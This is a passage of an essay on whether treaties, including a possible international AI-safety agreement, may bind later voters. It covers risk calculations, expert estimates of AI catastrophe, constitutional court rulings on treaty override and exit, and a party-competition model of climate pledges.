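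Levin and colleagues disagree with Lazarus about method. They think a single sweeping law either fails to win enough support or causes a shock that derails its implementation, so they prefer modest policies that gain supporters and grow stricter over time. This approach is easier to reconcile with democracy, because later voters keep the policies when they have come to want them. But it is slow, which is a drawback for a problem whose first defining feature, in their account, is that time is running out.

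### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much binding adds. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year without an agreement and 0.2% a year with one. Over 20 years, the total risk is about 18% without an agreement (1 − 0.99²⁰) and about 4% with a permanent one (1 − 0.998²⁰).

Suppose instead that voters can leave the agreement. Elections follow years 4, 8, 12 and 16, and each carries a 25% chance that a new government leaves for good. Leaving returns the yearly risk to 1%. The agreement then has about a 32% chance of lasting the full 20 years. Weighting each possible exit date by its probability gives a total risk of about 10%.

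| Arrangement | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|
| No agreement | 18.2% |
| Agreement with a 25% chance of exit at each election | 9.6% |
| Agreement with a 12.5% chance of exit at each election | 7.2% |
| Permanent agreement | 3.9% |

The agreement that voters can easily leave provides more than half of the possible reduction in risk. Making it permanent lowers the risk by another 5.7 percentage points. A measure that only halved the chance of exit, such as a long notice period, would achieve about 2.4 of those points and still let voters leave.

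The example also shows how inaction binds later voters. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody can vote after it. The chance that the catastrophe happens before the fourth election is 15% without an agreement and 3% under an agreement that holds until then.

How much a permanent agreement would reduce the risk depends heavily on what happens when one state leaves. If the other parties kept to the agreement and the yearly risk rose only to 0.4%, making it permanent would lower the cumulative risk by about 1.5 percentage points instead of 5.7.

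The figures so far apply only if the agreement works. A mistaken agreement could instead raise the risk, for example to 1% a year, compared with 0.2% outside it. This could happen if it stopped careful developers while a secret project went ahead, or if it blocked the research that would have made AI safe. If such an agreement is permanent, the total risk is 18.2%. If voters have a 25% chance of leaving at each election, the total is 12.8%, so binding them adds 5.4 percentage points. Binding them adds more if they would be quicker to leave an agreement that does harm. The next table shows the net effect of permanence as the chance of a mistake rises.

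| Chance that the agreement is a mistake | Points of risk removed by permanence, if voters are equally likely to leave a good or a bad agreement | The same, if the chance of leaving a bad one is 50% at each election |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 40% | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| 60% | −1.0 | −2.8 |

If voters cannot tell a good agreement from a bad one, making an agreement permanent helps as long as the chance of a mistake is below about 51%. If voters are twice as likely to leave a bad agreement as a good one, that limit falls to about 40%. It would fall further if the calculation included harms short of catastrophe, such as delayed medicines.

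It is unclear how well voters could tell the higher yearly risk from the lower one. They would learn little from going 16 years without a catastrophe, because that is 85% likely at the higher risk and 97% likely at the lower one. They would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as safety tests and progress in research on controlling AI. The government that signs the agreement has the same difficulty and less of this evidence than its successors will have.

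### How likely an AI catastrophe is

Estimates of the risk from AI vary enormously, partly because people are estimating different things. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that defined the risk clearly. In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity died within five years, with separate answers depending on how fast AI advances by 2030. If AI is still only a capable assistant by then, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work, the figures were 5% and 10%.

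A 5% risk by 2050 is about 0.2% a year, a fifth of the figure in the worked example. If an agreement cut that risk in the same proportion as before, making the agreement permanent would remove about 1.2 percentage points of risk over 20 years. A catastrophe of this size would kill more than 800 million people, so that reduction is still large, equivalent to roughly ten million fewer expected deaths.

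Some people who build AI give much higher figures. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading developers of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A 10% chance over a decade is just over 1% a year, close to the invented figure. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports other estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave a figure of about 50% without a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown.

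In the best-known survey of researchers, from 2023, 1,321 people estimated the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked a similar question beforehand, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%. People who attend a talk on AI risk are hardly typical, and the same problem may affect any panel whose members chose to take part.

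*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports more alarming results but uses a lower threshold for catastrophe. The study asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. Assuming governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the average for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%. A catastrophe could be a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars. The Forecasting Research Institute used the same sum to define a much smaller kind of harm, a single event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage. Its median expert thought such an event 62% likely by 2050.

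None of these figures is a measured frequency. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, says anyone who gives such a number is making "a wild guess". Forecasters have a record on shorter-term questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term existential risk.

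Some critics argue that the risk is overstated because nobody has shown how the catastrophe would happen. The AI researcher Gary Marcus takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Other critics, cited in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, say that speculation about the far future draws attention away from discrimination, lost privacy and other harms that AI already causes.

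Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. Electricity's benefits took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Hospitals and other places where errors are dangerous adopt AI even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will have time to adapt and can keep control without drastic measures. They recommend making society more resilient and reducing uncertainty about AI, but they do not estimate the probability of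 catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on adoption is good, but it bears less on the scenario that worries Hubinger and others. They think the risks come mainly from how people deploy AI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, fears that AI could start improving itself rapidly and that humans would permanently lose control of it. This could begin inside one company, even if hospitals and factories adopt AI slowly. AI has also become much more autonomous since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, and better at speeding up AI research, which weakens the part of their case that relies on agents being unreliable. However, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control.

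The forecasters on the institute's panel also disagreed about whether there would be warnings before a catastrophe. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, governments can wait for better evidence before entrenching any commitments, but not if the first serious failure leaves no chance to respond.

These estimates cover the danger from AI but not how far an international agreement would reduce it, and the worked example requires both. A person could accept Hubinger's figure and still think a treaty would make matters worse.

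### Disagreement about the risk itself

Reasonable people disagree about how dangerous AI is and about what to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an exercise for 22 forecasters and specialists who held opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. When informed people differ by this much, a government cannot assume that voters who reject its treaty are ignorant or short-sighted.

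Defenders can reply that disagreement is no reason to assume that the sceptics are right. Someone who thinks each group equally likely to be correct should put the risk at about 10%. Waiting for a consensus also favours the sceptics, because AI development continues in the meantime. Governments can later lift a restriction that proves needless, but they may have no chance to reconsider if they wrongly leave AI unrestricted.

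Catastrophic risk is a strong reason to adopt a restriction but a weaker reason to entrench it. A majority that believes the worried experts can vote for an agreement, and a later majority that believes the sceptics has the same right to judge. The best argument for entrenchment is that the later majority's mistake could be irreversible. That justifies making it wait and re-examine the evidence, but not ignoring evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The parties should therefore specify in the agreement what evidence would loosen its restrictions and when they will review that evidence. Otherwise, sceptical voters could turn out to be right and still have no way to loosen the restrictions.

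### False emergencies

A government that wants to entrench a policy has a reason to describe the alternative as a catastrophe. The preamble to the 1961 drug convention calls addiction a "serious evil" and a danger to mankind, and the convention still restricts cannabis in countries whose voters no longer see the drug that way. In estimates collected by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave all 24 kinds of AI risk, including false information and unemployment, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. If that level of risk were enough to justify binding later voters, a government could prevent its successors from changing much of its media and labour policy.

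People also suspect the motives of those who warn of the risk, but motives on either side are a poor guide to its size. Hubinger's statement came weeks before Anthropic expected to sell shares to the public, and some observers took it for marketing. But Coxon said he had left two months before his own shares would have vested. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop" while his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

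The reply to the objection is that the argument's premises exclude most policies that governments call urgent, because those policies can be reversed. A country that legalises cannabis and regrets it can ban it again, and one that cuts its tariffs can raise them. The end of humanity would be irreversible, so the dispute over AI is about whether AI could cause it and whether one government's exit would make it more likely.

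The government that proposes a policy is badly placed to judge whether it meets these conditions. An independent scientific assessment would help, as would the two-thirds vote that Rappaport and McGinnis favour for entrenched measures, but neither is foolproof. A sincere two-thirds majority can be wrong, and a rule that makes it harder to entrench a response to a false alarm also makes it harder to act on a real threat.

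### When the restriction is the mistake

Lifting a needless restriction would not undo all the harm it had done. If it delayed a new treatment by ten years, patients who died before it arrived would have permanently lost the chance to use it, even though society as a whole kept its choices open. A country might also permanently lose a technological lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal would forgo some of AI's benefits, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and open some paths to authoritarian rule. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

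Scher and colleagues answer that continuing to race is even more dangerous, including for democracy. They consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely. The comparison supports spending a lot to reduce the danger, but it cannot show that a particular treaty would reduce it, because nuclear regulators have decades of engineering experience to draw on and nobody has run a treaty like this one.

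If both errors can be permanent, their likelihood and size matter more than whether they are irreversible. Everyone dying is a far greater loss than a ten-year delay in medicine, which still favours the restriction when the risk is substantial and the treaty probably works. That advantage shrinks as the restriction grows longer and broader. Lazarus's proposal to make rules easy to tighten and hard to relax also becomes harder to defend, because it suits problems in which only lax rules do permanent harm. For AI, a better design might make relaxation slow but possible, and tie it to evidence so that a government could not relax the rules just because they were unpopular.

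### Danger as a reason to leave

Catastrophic risk can also be a reason to abandon a treaty, much as Jefferson's 1793 opinion excused a nation from performing one that gravely endangered it. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that authoritarian states would cheat, and that if the United States kept its promise, its rivals would catch up with or overtake it. They think inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments would be very unlikely to grant, and they expect monitoring to become harder as advanced AI gets cheaper to build. A government that believed a rival was secretly developing superintelligence would then have reason to leave the treaty to avoid a catastrophe, which is the same reason its predecessor had for joining.

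Supporters of an agreement reply that this is an argument for better inspection. Scher and colleagues propose that governments track the specialised chips that AI training requires by the thousand, and that the United States and China each check the other's compliance for itself rather than rely on trust. But they too concede that new methods of building AI could make their scheme less effective, and that some developments would make reliable monitoring impossible. A later government might therefore be bound by the same duties even as the protection that justified them weakened.

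An agreement could deal with part of this by setting different exit rules for different grounds. If another party is cheating, the restriction has already partly failed, and a state that remains bound may be in more danger than one that leaves. It should be able to suspend its duties quickly, at first only those that expose it to the cheating. If a new government merely thinks its predecessor was too worried, a long wait does it less harm and gives the others time to respond. But a government that wants to leave for the second reason can claim the first. The agreement could require it to show its evidence to the inspectors and the other parties, though an imminent threat may leave no time for a ruling, and intelligence agencies are reluctant to reveal their sources. Each state would ultimately judge the danger for itself, as Jefferson expected, and a government that falsely alleged cheating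 could be out of the agreement before anyone proved it wrong.

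## What constitutional courts allow

If a democracy owes its later voters a usable way out of a treaty, someone has to decide how soon they must have it and which branch of government may use it. Courts in several countries have ruled on parts of this, often in ordinary disputes over matters such as a tax bill or a betting licence. Their rulings show what a legal order permits, but they are not evidence of whether voters accept a treaty as binding, because judges who appeal to the will of the people are applying a constitutional principle rather than measuring public opinion.

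### When a later law conflicts with an earlier treaty

In Britain, no parliament can bind its successors. A 1919 Act on compensation for compulsory purchase provided that inconsistent provisions in other Acts would have no effect. Parliament set less generous terms for slum clearance in 1925, and the Court of Appeal ruled in 1934 that the later terms prevailed. The same rule applies to the statutes that give treaties effect in British law. The Safety of Rwanda Act 2024, which required courts to treat Rwanda as safe for asylum seekers, stated that international law does not affect the validity of an Act. A new government took office that July, abandoned the Rwanda scheme and had the Act repealed in 2025.

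Under this rule, a British government that wants to make a lasting promise has nothing stronger to offer than a treaty.

In the United States, when a statute conflicts with a treaty that courts can apply directly, the later one prevails. The Supreme Court relied on this rule in 1889 against Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese labourer who had lived in San Francisco for twelve years. He left for a visit to China in 1887 with a certificate that entitled him to return. Congress cancelled all such certificates while he was sailing back, although treaties with China protected his right to come and go. The court upheld the decision to turn him away because, in a phrase that Posner and Vermeule quote, "the last expression of the sovereign will must control".

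Posner and Vermeule treat this last-in-time rule as a form of the ban on legislative entrenchment, since no legislature can bind the next if the later law always prevails. The Supreme Court has applied the ban even where people had relied on a law. In 1846, Ohio's legislature "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat, on condition that its citizens gave land and money for public buildings. The legislature later moved the seat to Youngstown, and in 1879 the court let the move stand. Posner and Vermeule would let the earlier legislature specify which law prevails, and would favour the later law only if the earlier legislature had not done so.

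Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave fuller democratic reasons for a similar result in its *Order of the Second Senate of 15 December 2015*. The case concerned a married couple who objected to their 2004 tax bill. The husband had worked in both Germany and Turkey, and a 1985 treaty exempted his Turkish wages from German tax. But in 2003 the German parliament, the Bundestag, had made such exemptions depend on proof that the worker had paid the foreign tax or that the other country had waived it. The couple had no proof, so the tax office taxed the Turkish wages too. The Federal Finance Court thought the 2003 law broke the treaty and was therefore unconstitutional, so it referred the case to the Constitutional Court.

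The majority upheld the law, reasoning first that a later statute can displace most treaties. The German constitution places the general rules of international law, such as custom, above ordinary statutes, but most treaties enter German law through an Act of approval and have only the rank of that Act.

The majority also reasoned that a newly elected parliament must be able to revise what earlier ones enacted, because "power in democracy is always temporary in nature". Parliament approves treaties so that they have democratic support and the executive cannot commit the country alone. Approval that bound every later parliament would defeat that purpose. The majority added that only the executive can denounce a treaty, so a parliament that could not legislate against one would permanently lose part of its power.

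This freedom has limits. German courts assume that parliament did not intend to break a treaty unless it clearly said so, as it did in 2003 when it made its rule apply "irrespective of such treaty". The other state can also still seek remedies under international law, including reparation.

Justice Doris König dissented, calling the majority's view outdated for a country linked to others by many treaties. She saw a conflict between two constitutional principles, democracy and the rule of law, and thought the majority had given all the weight to democracy. In her view, courts should consider the importance and urgency of the new law, its effect on people who benefit from the treaty, the consequences of a breach, and whether the state could reasonably have ended or changed the obligation by lawful means. Under her approach, parliament should first ask the executive to act, and could legislate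 against the treaty only if the executive refused or failed to act, or if no lawful exit was available within a reasonable time.

The tax law failed that test. König accepted that its aim of stopping people from avoiding tax in both countries was legitimate, but she saw no urgency. Germany could have given notice to end the treaty as early as 2003, when the Bundestag was debating the law. It finally gave notice in July 2009, and the treaty ended seventeen months later. The replacement treaty lets Germany tax income that would otherwise escape tax in both countries. Giving notice was lawful and led to much the same result as the tax law, which is good evidence for her view of this case.

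### The dispute over treaty override

Hohnerlein accepted in 2022 that treaties can constrain later majorities too much, but argued that treaty override is the wrong remedy. He found it contradictory for a constitution to let a government and parliament make binding promises to other states and then let parliament break them by ordinary statute. Kelsen had argued similarly that a constitution which grants the power to make treaties also adopts the idea of a treaty. Courts in Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland give treaties precedence over statutes without an express constitutional rule requiring it, so the lack of such a rule did not force the German court to its conclusion.

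Hohnerlein also doubts that override gives voters much freedom in practice. A state that breaks a treaty may face retaliation, compensation claims and a loss of trust, so legislators usually avoid a breach even if their own courts would allow it. At home, supporters of a policy that would breach a treaty have to show both that it is a good policy and that it is worth breaking international law for. He does not think sovereignty requires override either, because a country whose constitution puts treaties above statutes can still amend the constitution.

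The American cases suggest another objection, that the people harmed by an override often have no vote. Chae Chan Ping could not vote in the country that shut him out. In 1998 the Supreme Court refused to halt the execution of Ángel Breard, a Paraguayan whom the Virginia police had never told of his treaty right to contact his consulate. He had not raised the violation in the state courts, and the justices held that even if the treaty gave him a right to raise it later, a 1996 Act of Congress had since removed that right. Overriding a human rights treaty could also harm an unpopular minority at home.

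The best case for override is that, when powers are divided so that only the executive can leave a treaty, a parliament without override depends on the executive to carry out its wishes. Hohnerlein replies that a parliamentary majority can usually get its government to act. That is a fair reply for Germany, where the Bundestag elects and can replace the chancellor. It is much weaker for the United States, where a president who likes a treaty can ignore Congress's objections to it.

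Override can also be less destructive than withdrawal. Denouncing the treaty with Turkey over one rule would have ended all of it, and people with income in both countries would have risked being taxed twice. The majority thought Turkey might have been worse off too, since it would have lost the chance to adjust the disputed point through later practice. Override also resembles the rule that a government may break a contract if it pays damages, because the new policy goes ahead and the other state can claim reparation. But the resemblance depends on the other state pressing its claim. Turkey took no specific steps to press one, so Germany changed the bargain with little visible consequence apart from the harm to its reputation that König feared.

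König's position keeps most of the advantages of both views. Parliament can still override a treaty when it has no other remedy, but not merely because override is quicker than negotiating. The drawback is that judges have to weigh the importance of a policy against good faith towards other states, though König would give parliament some latitude. Her test is also hard to apply to human rights treaties without an exit clause. The lack of a lawful exit counts in favour of override, but override is most dangerous for these treaties, so a court would have to rely on her other factors, above all the effect on the people the treaty protects.

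### Whether a state must be able to leave

A legislature cannot override every commitment by passing a later law. European Union law takes precedence over German statutes, so the Bundestag cannot escape an EU rule this way. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* let Germany ratify the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the EU its first express exit clause, but held that the constitution permits transfers of power to the EU only if they are in principle revocable. The treaties have no end date, but neither the other members nor the EU may prevent Germany from leaving. The court also held that only the German people, by a direct decision, can take the country irrevocably into a European federal state.

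Halberstam and Mollers (2009) read the exit clause as making explicit a right of withdrawal that members already had. The two German rulings are consistent on this point. The judges did not object to leaving taking years when parliament could override the treaty, but they insisted that the state be able to leave when parliament could not. The 2009 judgment set no general limit on how long leaving may take or how much it may cost, however, and a right to leave in principle may be of little use to a government with a four-year term.

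Hohnerlein thinks the judgment concerns sovereignty more than democracy, because the EU has a parliament and legislative process through which voters can change some of its rules without their country leaving. He takes a similar view of a French decision from 2005. France had abolished the death penalty in 1981, and its president asked the Constitutional Council whether the country could join two treaties that ban it in all circumstances. The Council approved the European one, a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, from which a state can withdraw. It found that the other, a United Nations protocol with no exit clause, would bind France irrevocably, even if an exceptional danger threatened the nation's existence. France therefore had to amend its constitution before joining. It did so in February 2007 and joined the protocol that October.

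The French decision allowed commitments without an exit but made them harder to enter, by requiring a constitutional amendment first. An amendment that the president submits to parliament instead of a referendum needs three-fifths of the votes cast, close to what Rappaport and McGinnis recommend for entrenched laws. But the Council considered only emergencies, not whether a later majority might simply want the death penalty back.

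A Bavarian case addressed that kind of change directly, although it concerned an agreement among Germany's sixteen states. In a 2012 treaty, the states had agreed to open sports betting to private companies, with no more than 20 licences nationwide, and no state could leave for nine years. Betting companies challenged the treaty, partly on the ground that so long a term was undemocratic. In *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 25. September 2015*, Bavaria's constitutional court held that democracy does not require that a state be able to leave within the current parliamentary term, or as soon as a new parliament meets. But it ruled that an agreement that comprehensively regulates an important field of state legislation may bind the state for longer than a Bavarian parliament's five-year term only in exceptional cases. The court's examples were creating a costly organisation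 and trying a new regulatory model that needs longer testing.

The court upheld the nine years, explaining in its press release on the decision (*Pressemitteilung*, 2015) that the treaty partly liberalised the betting market for the first time and that the states could carry out the plan only in stages. Bavarians elected new parliaments in 2013 and 2018, and neither could take the state out of the treaty on its own. The treaty did have a safeguard that Jefferson would have supported, because it would lapse in June 2021 unless at least 13 of the 16 state premiers voted to continue it. If continued, it would have bound only the states that had agreed, and any of them could have left at the end of a calendar year.

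The experiment that justified the long term went badly. Weeks after the decision, a court in Hesse halted the award of the 20 licences, and the authorities issued the first sports betting licences only in October 2020, after the states had agreed to lift the cap. The states could correct the policy before the nine years were up, but only unanimously, so a Bavarian majority that wanted something different could not have acted alone. A court that accepts a long term to allow an experiment might reasonably ask for an earlier exit if the experiment never starts.

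The Bavarian judges also struck down two provisions of the treaty. One let the state premiers change the number of licences with 13 votes, and the other let a joint committee issue binding rules on advertising. The judges accepted the committee's majority votes on individual permits, because these only applied rules that the parliaments had approved. But they would not let a joint body make new rules for which no single state was answerable. This complicates the common proposal to make long treaties more flexible by letting a joint body update them by majority vote, because the updates can bind the parties to rules that their parliaments never approved.

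### When delay restricts later freedom

All of these cases concern how far a past decision may bind a later majority. In March 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered how far a failure to act may also bind one. The country's 2019 climate law required emissions in 2030 to be at least 55% below their 1990 level but contained too little detail about what would happen afterwards. A group of mostly young people complained that this left the hardest work to them.

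The court reasoned from a carbon budget, the total Germany could still emit while doing its share to limit global warming. Government advisers had put this at 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020, and the law allowed emissions that would use up most of it by 2030. Since nearly everything people do still causes emissions, the cuts needed after that could restrict almost every freedom the constitution protects. The judges therefore found that the generous allowance before 2030 already interfered with freedom after 2030. They accepted that the budget figure was uncertain, but thought parliament had to take it into account.

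This is strong legal support for the claim that inaction also binds later voters, but the remedy was modest. The court did not find the 2030 target unconstitutional, and it gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out reductions for the years after 2030. Within months the Bundestag raised the 2030 target to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 the next Bundestag loosened the law by no longer holding each sector to its own yearly target. The constitution now sets some limit on how much a majority may postpone, but the ruling does not require a treaty that voters cannot leave, and each new parliament can still choose how to stay within the limit.

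The reasoning also depends on a feature of climate change that many other risks lack. A tonne emitted today uses up a measurable part of a limited total, so the judges could estimate how much would be left for later voters. Such an estimate would be much harder for a danger whose probability experts put anywhere from near zero to over 50%.

In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice concluded that customary law requires states to prevent significant harm to the climate and to cooperate, whether or not they belong to the climate treaties. A state that left the Paris Agreement would still have these duties, though it would no longer have to follow the treaty's procedures. The opinion is not binding, and the customary duties are less precise than treaty rules. But if other courts follow it, a new government will gain less legal freedom from withdrawing than the exit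 clause suggests.

### Hohnerlein's standard

Hohnerlein argues that constitutional courts and legislators should examine an international commitment when the state enters it, before any later majority has to break it. He thinks a democratic constitution already limits the power to make treaties, much as it stops a majority from rigging the next election. Under his standard, courts and legislators would decide whether the state may take on an international duty to keep certain policies, while parliament would remain free to choose which policies to pursue.

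The standard first requires that a treaty serve a legitimate international purpose if it is to bind later legislation. Several governments' shared wish to protect a domestic programme from their successors is not enough. A treaty with a genuine international purpose may also suit the party that signed it. If three governments agreed by treaty never to tax incomes above 40%, but none could point to a problem that requires a common ceiling, the treaty would fail the standard, however easy it was to leave.

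In the 2009 judgment, by contrast, the Federal Constitutional Court listed fields that are especially sensitive for national democracy, including criminal law, taxation, social policy and education. Hohnerlein thinks such a list would be a poor guide to treaties in general. It would rule out useful agreements in the listed fields, such as one on the human right to a fair trial, while allowing governments to entrench almost anything in the others. If each country had its own list, countries would also find it hard to agree on anything.

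The next step is to decide whether the treaty is constitutional or cooperative. A constitutional treaty protects rights, democracy or other states from serious harm. Hohnerlein's examples include human rights treaties, the ban on the use of force, and rules against helping companies evade other countries' taxes. Like a constitution, such a treaty can bind later majorities because it guards against failings of majority rule itself. A cooperative treaty pursues a policy the parties could reasonably have declined, such as a common market, and it must address a problem they cannot solve as well separately. Such problems include cross-border pollution and competition between countries to attract companies by offering lax rules.

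Most treaties can change only if every party agrees, which strongly favors whoever prefers the existing rules. If a treaty allows amendment by majority and gives people outside government a real say in the process, a new majority can pursue change without leaving. The better the opportunities for reform, the longer the treaty may postpone exit.

The last step is to decide when exit must be possible. For cooperative treaties, Hohnerlein draws on the Bavarian court in using one parliamentary term as the reference point. An immediate right to leave would defeat the purpose of a treaty, but an election must eventually be able to lead to exit. A constitutional treaty with realistic prospects of reform may need no exit clause, or only one for use as a last resort if reform fails. Hohnerlein even finds it plausible that a country whose constitution commits it to human rights treaties should have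 to amend the constitution before leaving one.

Suppose two neighbouring countries share a fishing ground and agree on catch limits. Their aim is legitimate, since each can ruin the stock for the other, and the treaty is cooperative. If either can veto changes to the limits, each should be able to leave after roughly four or five years. A longer term is easier to defend if an independent commission can adjust the limits and fishing communities have a say in its decisions. A twenty-year term with a veto would be very hard to justify.

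The classification is the most contestable part of the standard. Waldron's point that reasonable people disagree applies to rights as well as policies, and some human rights treaties are quite specific, such as one that requires states to educate disabled children in the general school system. Hohnerlein replies that states usually draft such treaties after long deliberation, and that it is sensible to separate arguments about basic rights from everyday policymaking. That is a reason to give a rights treaty some stability, but a weaker reason to deny an outvoted party any exit. Governments would also have an incentive to describe a favoured policy as protection from serious harm. An agreement on dangerous technology could plausibly belong to either group.

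The first step may also exclude less than it appears to. Hohnerlein wants judges to defer to governments on foreign policy and intervene only when a treaty has no plausible link to an international concern, but a capable lawyer can find such a link for most policies. In 2014 the US Supreme Court decided the case of a microbiologist who had been convicted under a law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention for trying to poison a neighbour. Justice Clarence Thomas would have limited treaties to dealings with other nations, excluding purely domestic affairs. The majority avoided the constitutional question by interpreting the law as not covering her crime. Hohnerlein approves of this kind of narrow reading, which lets a court reduce what a treaty requires without breaching it.

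No court has adopted the whole standard. It works best before a state joins a treaty, when judges can still require a reservation, a renegotiation or a constitutional amendment. Once the treaty is in force, a national ruling will rarely release the state from its duties under international law, though a court could tell the government to renegotiate or withdraw. Hohnerlein also suggests that treaties might take precedence over later statutes only if they met the standard when the state joined them. His alternative would therefore still let parliament override a treaty by statute, but only if the treaty had bound it too tightly from the start.

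## What models and survey experiments show about voters

Courts that protect a later majority's freedom assume that the majority wants that freedom. Political scientists have studied this question with mathematical models of party competition and with experiments in which survey respondents read different versions of a story. They have learned much more about why people support or oppose treaties than about whether people mind being bound by one.

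### A model of two parties and a climate pledge

Under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own target for cutting emissions, and a government that misses the target faces criticism but no formal penalty. Melnick and Smith (2025), in *Shaming Paris*, model one such country. It has a Green party, a Brown party and a median voter, whose vote decides the election. Green finds emission cuts cheapest, Brown finds them most expensive, and the voter is in between. The game has four steps:

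1. The party in office pledges a target.
2. The voter sees the pledge, works out what each party would do about it, and votes.
3. The winner decides how far to cut emissions.
4. Other countries compare the cuts with the pledge. If the cuts fall short, the governing party pays a "shaming cost", a loss of reputation.

The party that has to meet the pledge may therefore not be the one that made it.

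Leaving aside what other countries do, a party or voter values cuts of size *a* at *a* − (λ/2)*a*², where λ measures how burdensome they find cuts. Their ideal cuts are therefore 1/λ. If other countries can observe cuts exactly, a government will keep a pledge to cut more than this only if the pledge is at most (1 + √(2λσ))/λ, where σ is the loss it suffers from being shamed. If the pledge is larger, it prefers to make its ideal cuts and be shamed.

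Suppose λ is 1 for Green, 2 for Brown and 1.5 for the voter. Without a pledge, Green would cut by 1 and Brown by 0.5, while the voter would prefer a cut of about 0.67. The table shows the effects of different pledges.

| Pledge | Cuts if Green wins | Cuts if Brown wins | Voter's payoff if Green wins | Voter's payoff if Brown wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Green pledges 0.7 (σ = 0.04) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
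| Green pledges 1 (σ = 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brown pledges 2 (σ = 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.31 |

A Green government that cares only about policy uses the pledge to constrain Brown. When shaming is severe, Green pledges 1, its own ideal, and Brown would rather double its cuts than be shamed. When shaming is mild, Brown would ignore a pledge that high, so Green settles for 0.7, the most that Brown would honour. Brown cannot constrain Green in the same way, because a target is only a minimum and Green wants to exceed Brown's ideal anyway.

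Critics of entrenchment object to commitments like the pledge of 1. The voter would be better off with Brown's own policy but gets Green's whoever wins, so the election no longer decides anything on this issue. The looser pledge of 0.7 leaves the voter slightly better off, because it moves Brown closer to what the voter wants. Other countries gain from the extra cuts under both pledges, which counts in favour of both under Rodrik's later test.

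Parties that care only about winning office behave differently. Green still pledges 1 if shaming is severe enough, because Brown then loses the advantage of being cheaper. Brown pledges 2 without intending to meet it. Green would meet that target to avoid being shamed, at great expense to the voter, so the voter becomes more likely to choose Brown. If elected, Brown ignores the target and accepts the shaming. An ambitious commitment is therefore not good evidence that the government that made it wants it kept.

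Melnick and Smith illustrate this with Britain. In December 2020, Boris Johnson's Conservative government pledged to cut emissions by at least 68% from their 1990 level by 2030. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, a later Conservative prime minister, delayed the phase-out of petrol cars and gas boilers, hoping to present the Conservatives as the cheaper choice against Labour. The sequence loosely fits the model, but it does not show that Johnson made the pledge to trap Labour, and other issues decided the 2024 election, which Labour won.

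The model is relevant to entrenchment because it includes a penalty for abandoning the pledge but none for making it. But its voters care only about the cost of policy and the parties' other merits. They do not resent a pledge for outlasting the government that made it, and no party can campaign to leave the agreement, so the model cannot show whether binding an opponent causes backlash.

### Whether voters punish a broken promise

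In the model, the punishment for breaking a commitment comes from abroad. If a country's own voters also punished governments for this, a treaty would constrain governments more, and it would be harder to call the result undemocratic. Political scientists call the approval a leader loses by breaking a commitment an "audience cost". It is difficult to measure because voters who seem to object to the broken commitment may simply dislike the new policy.

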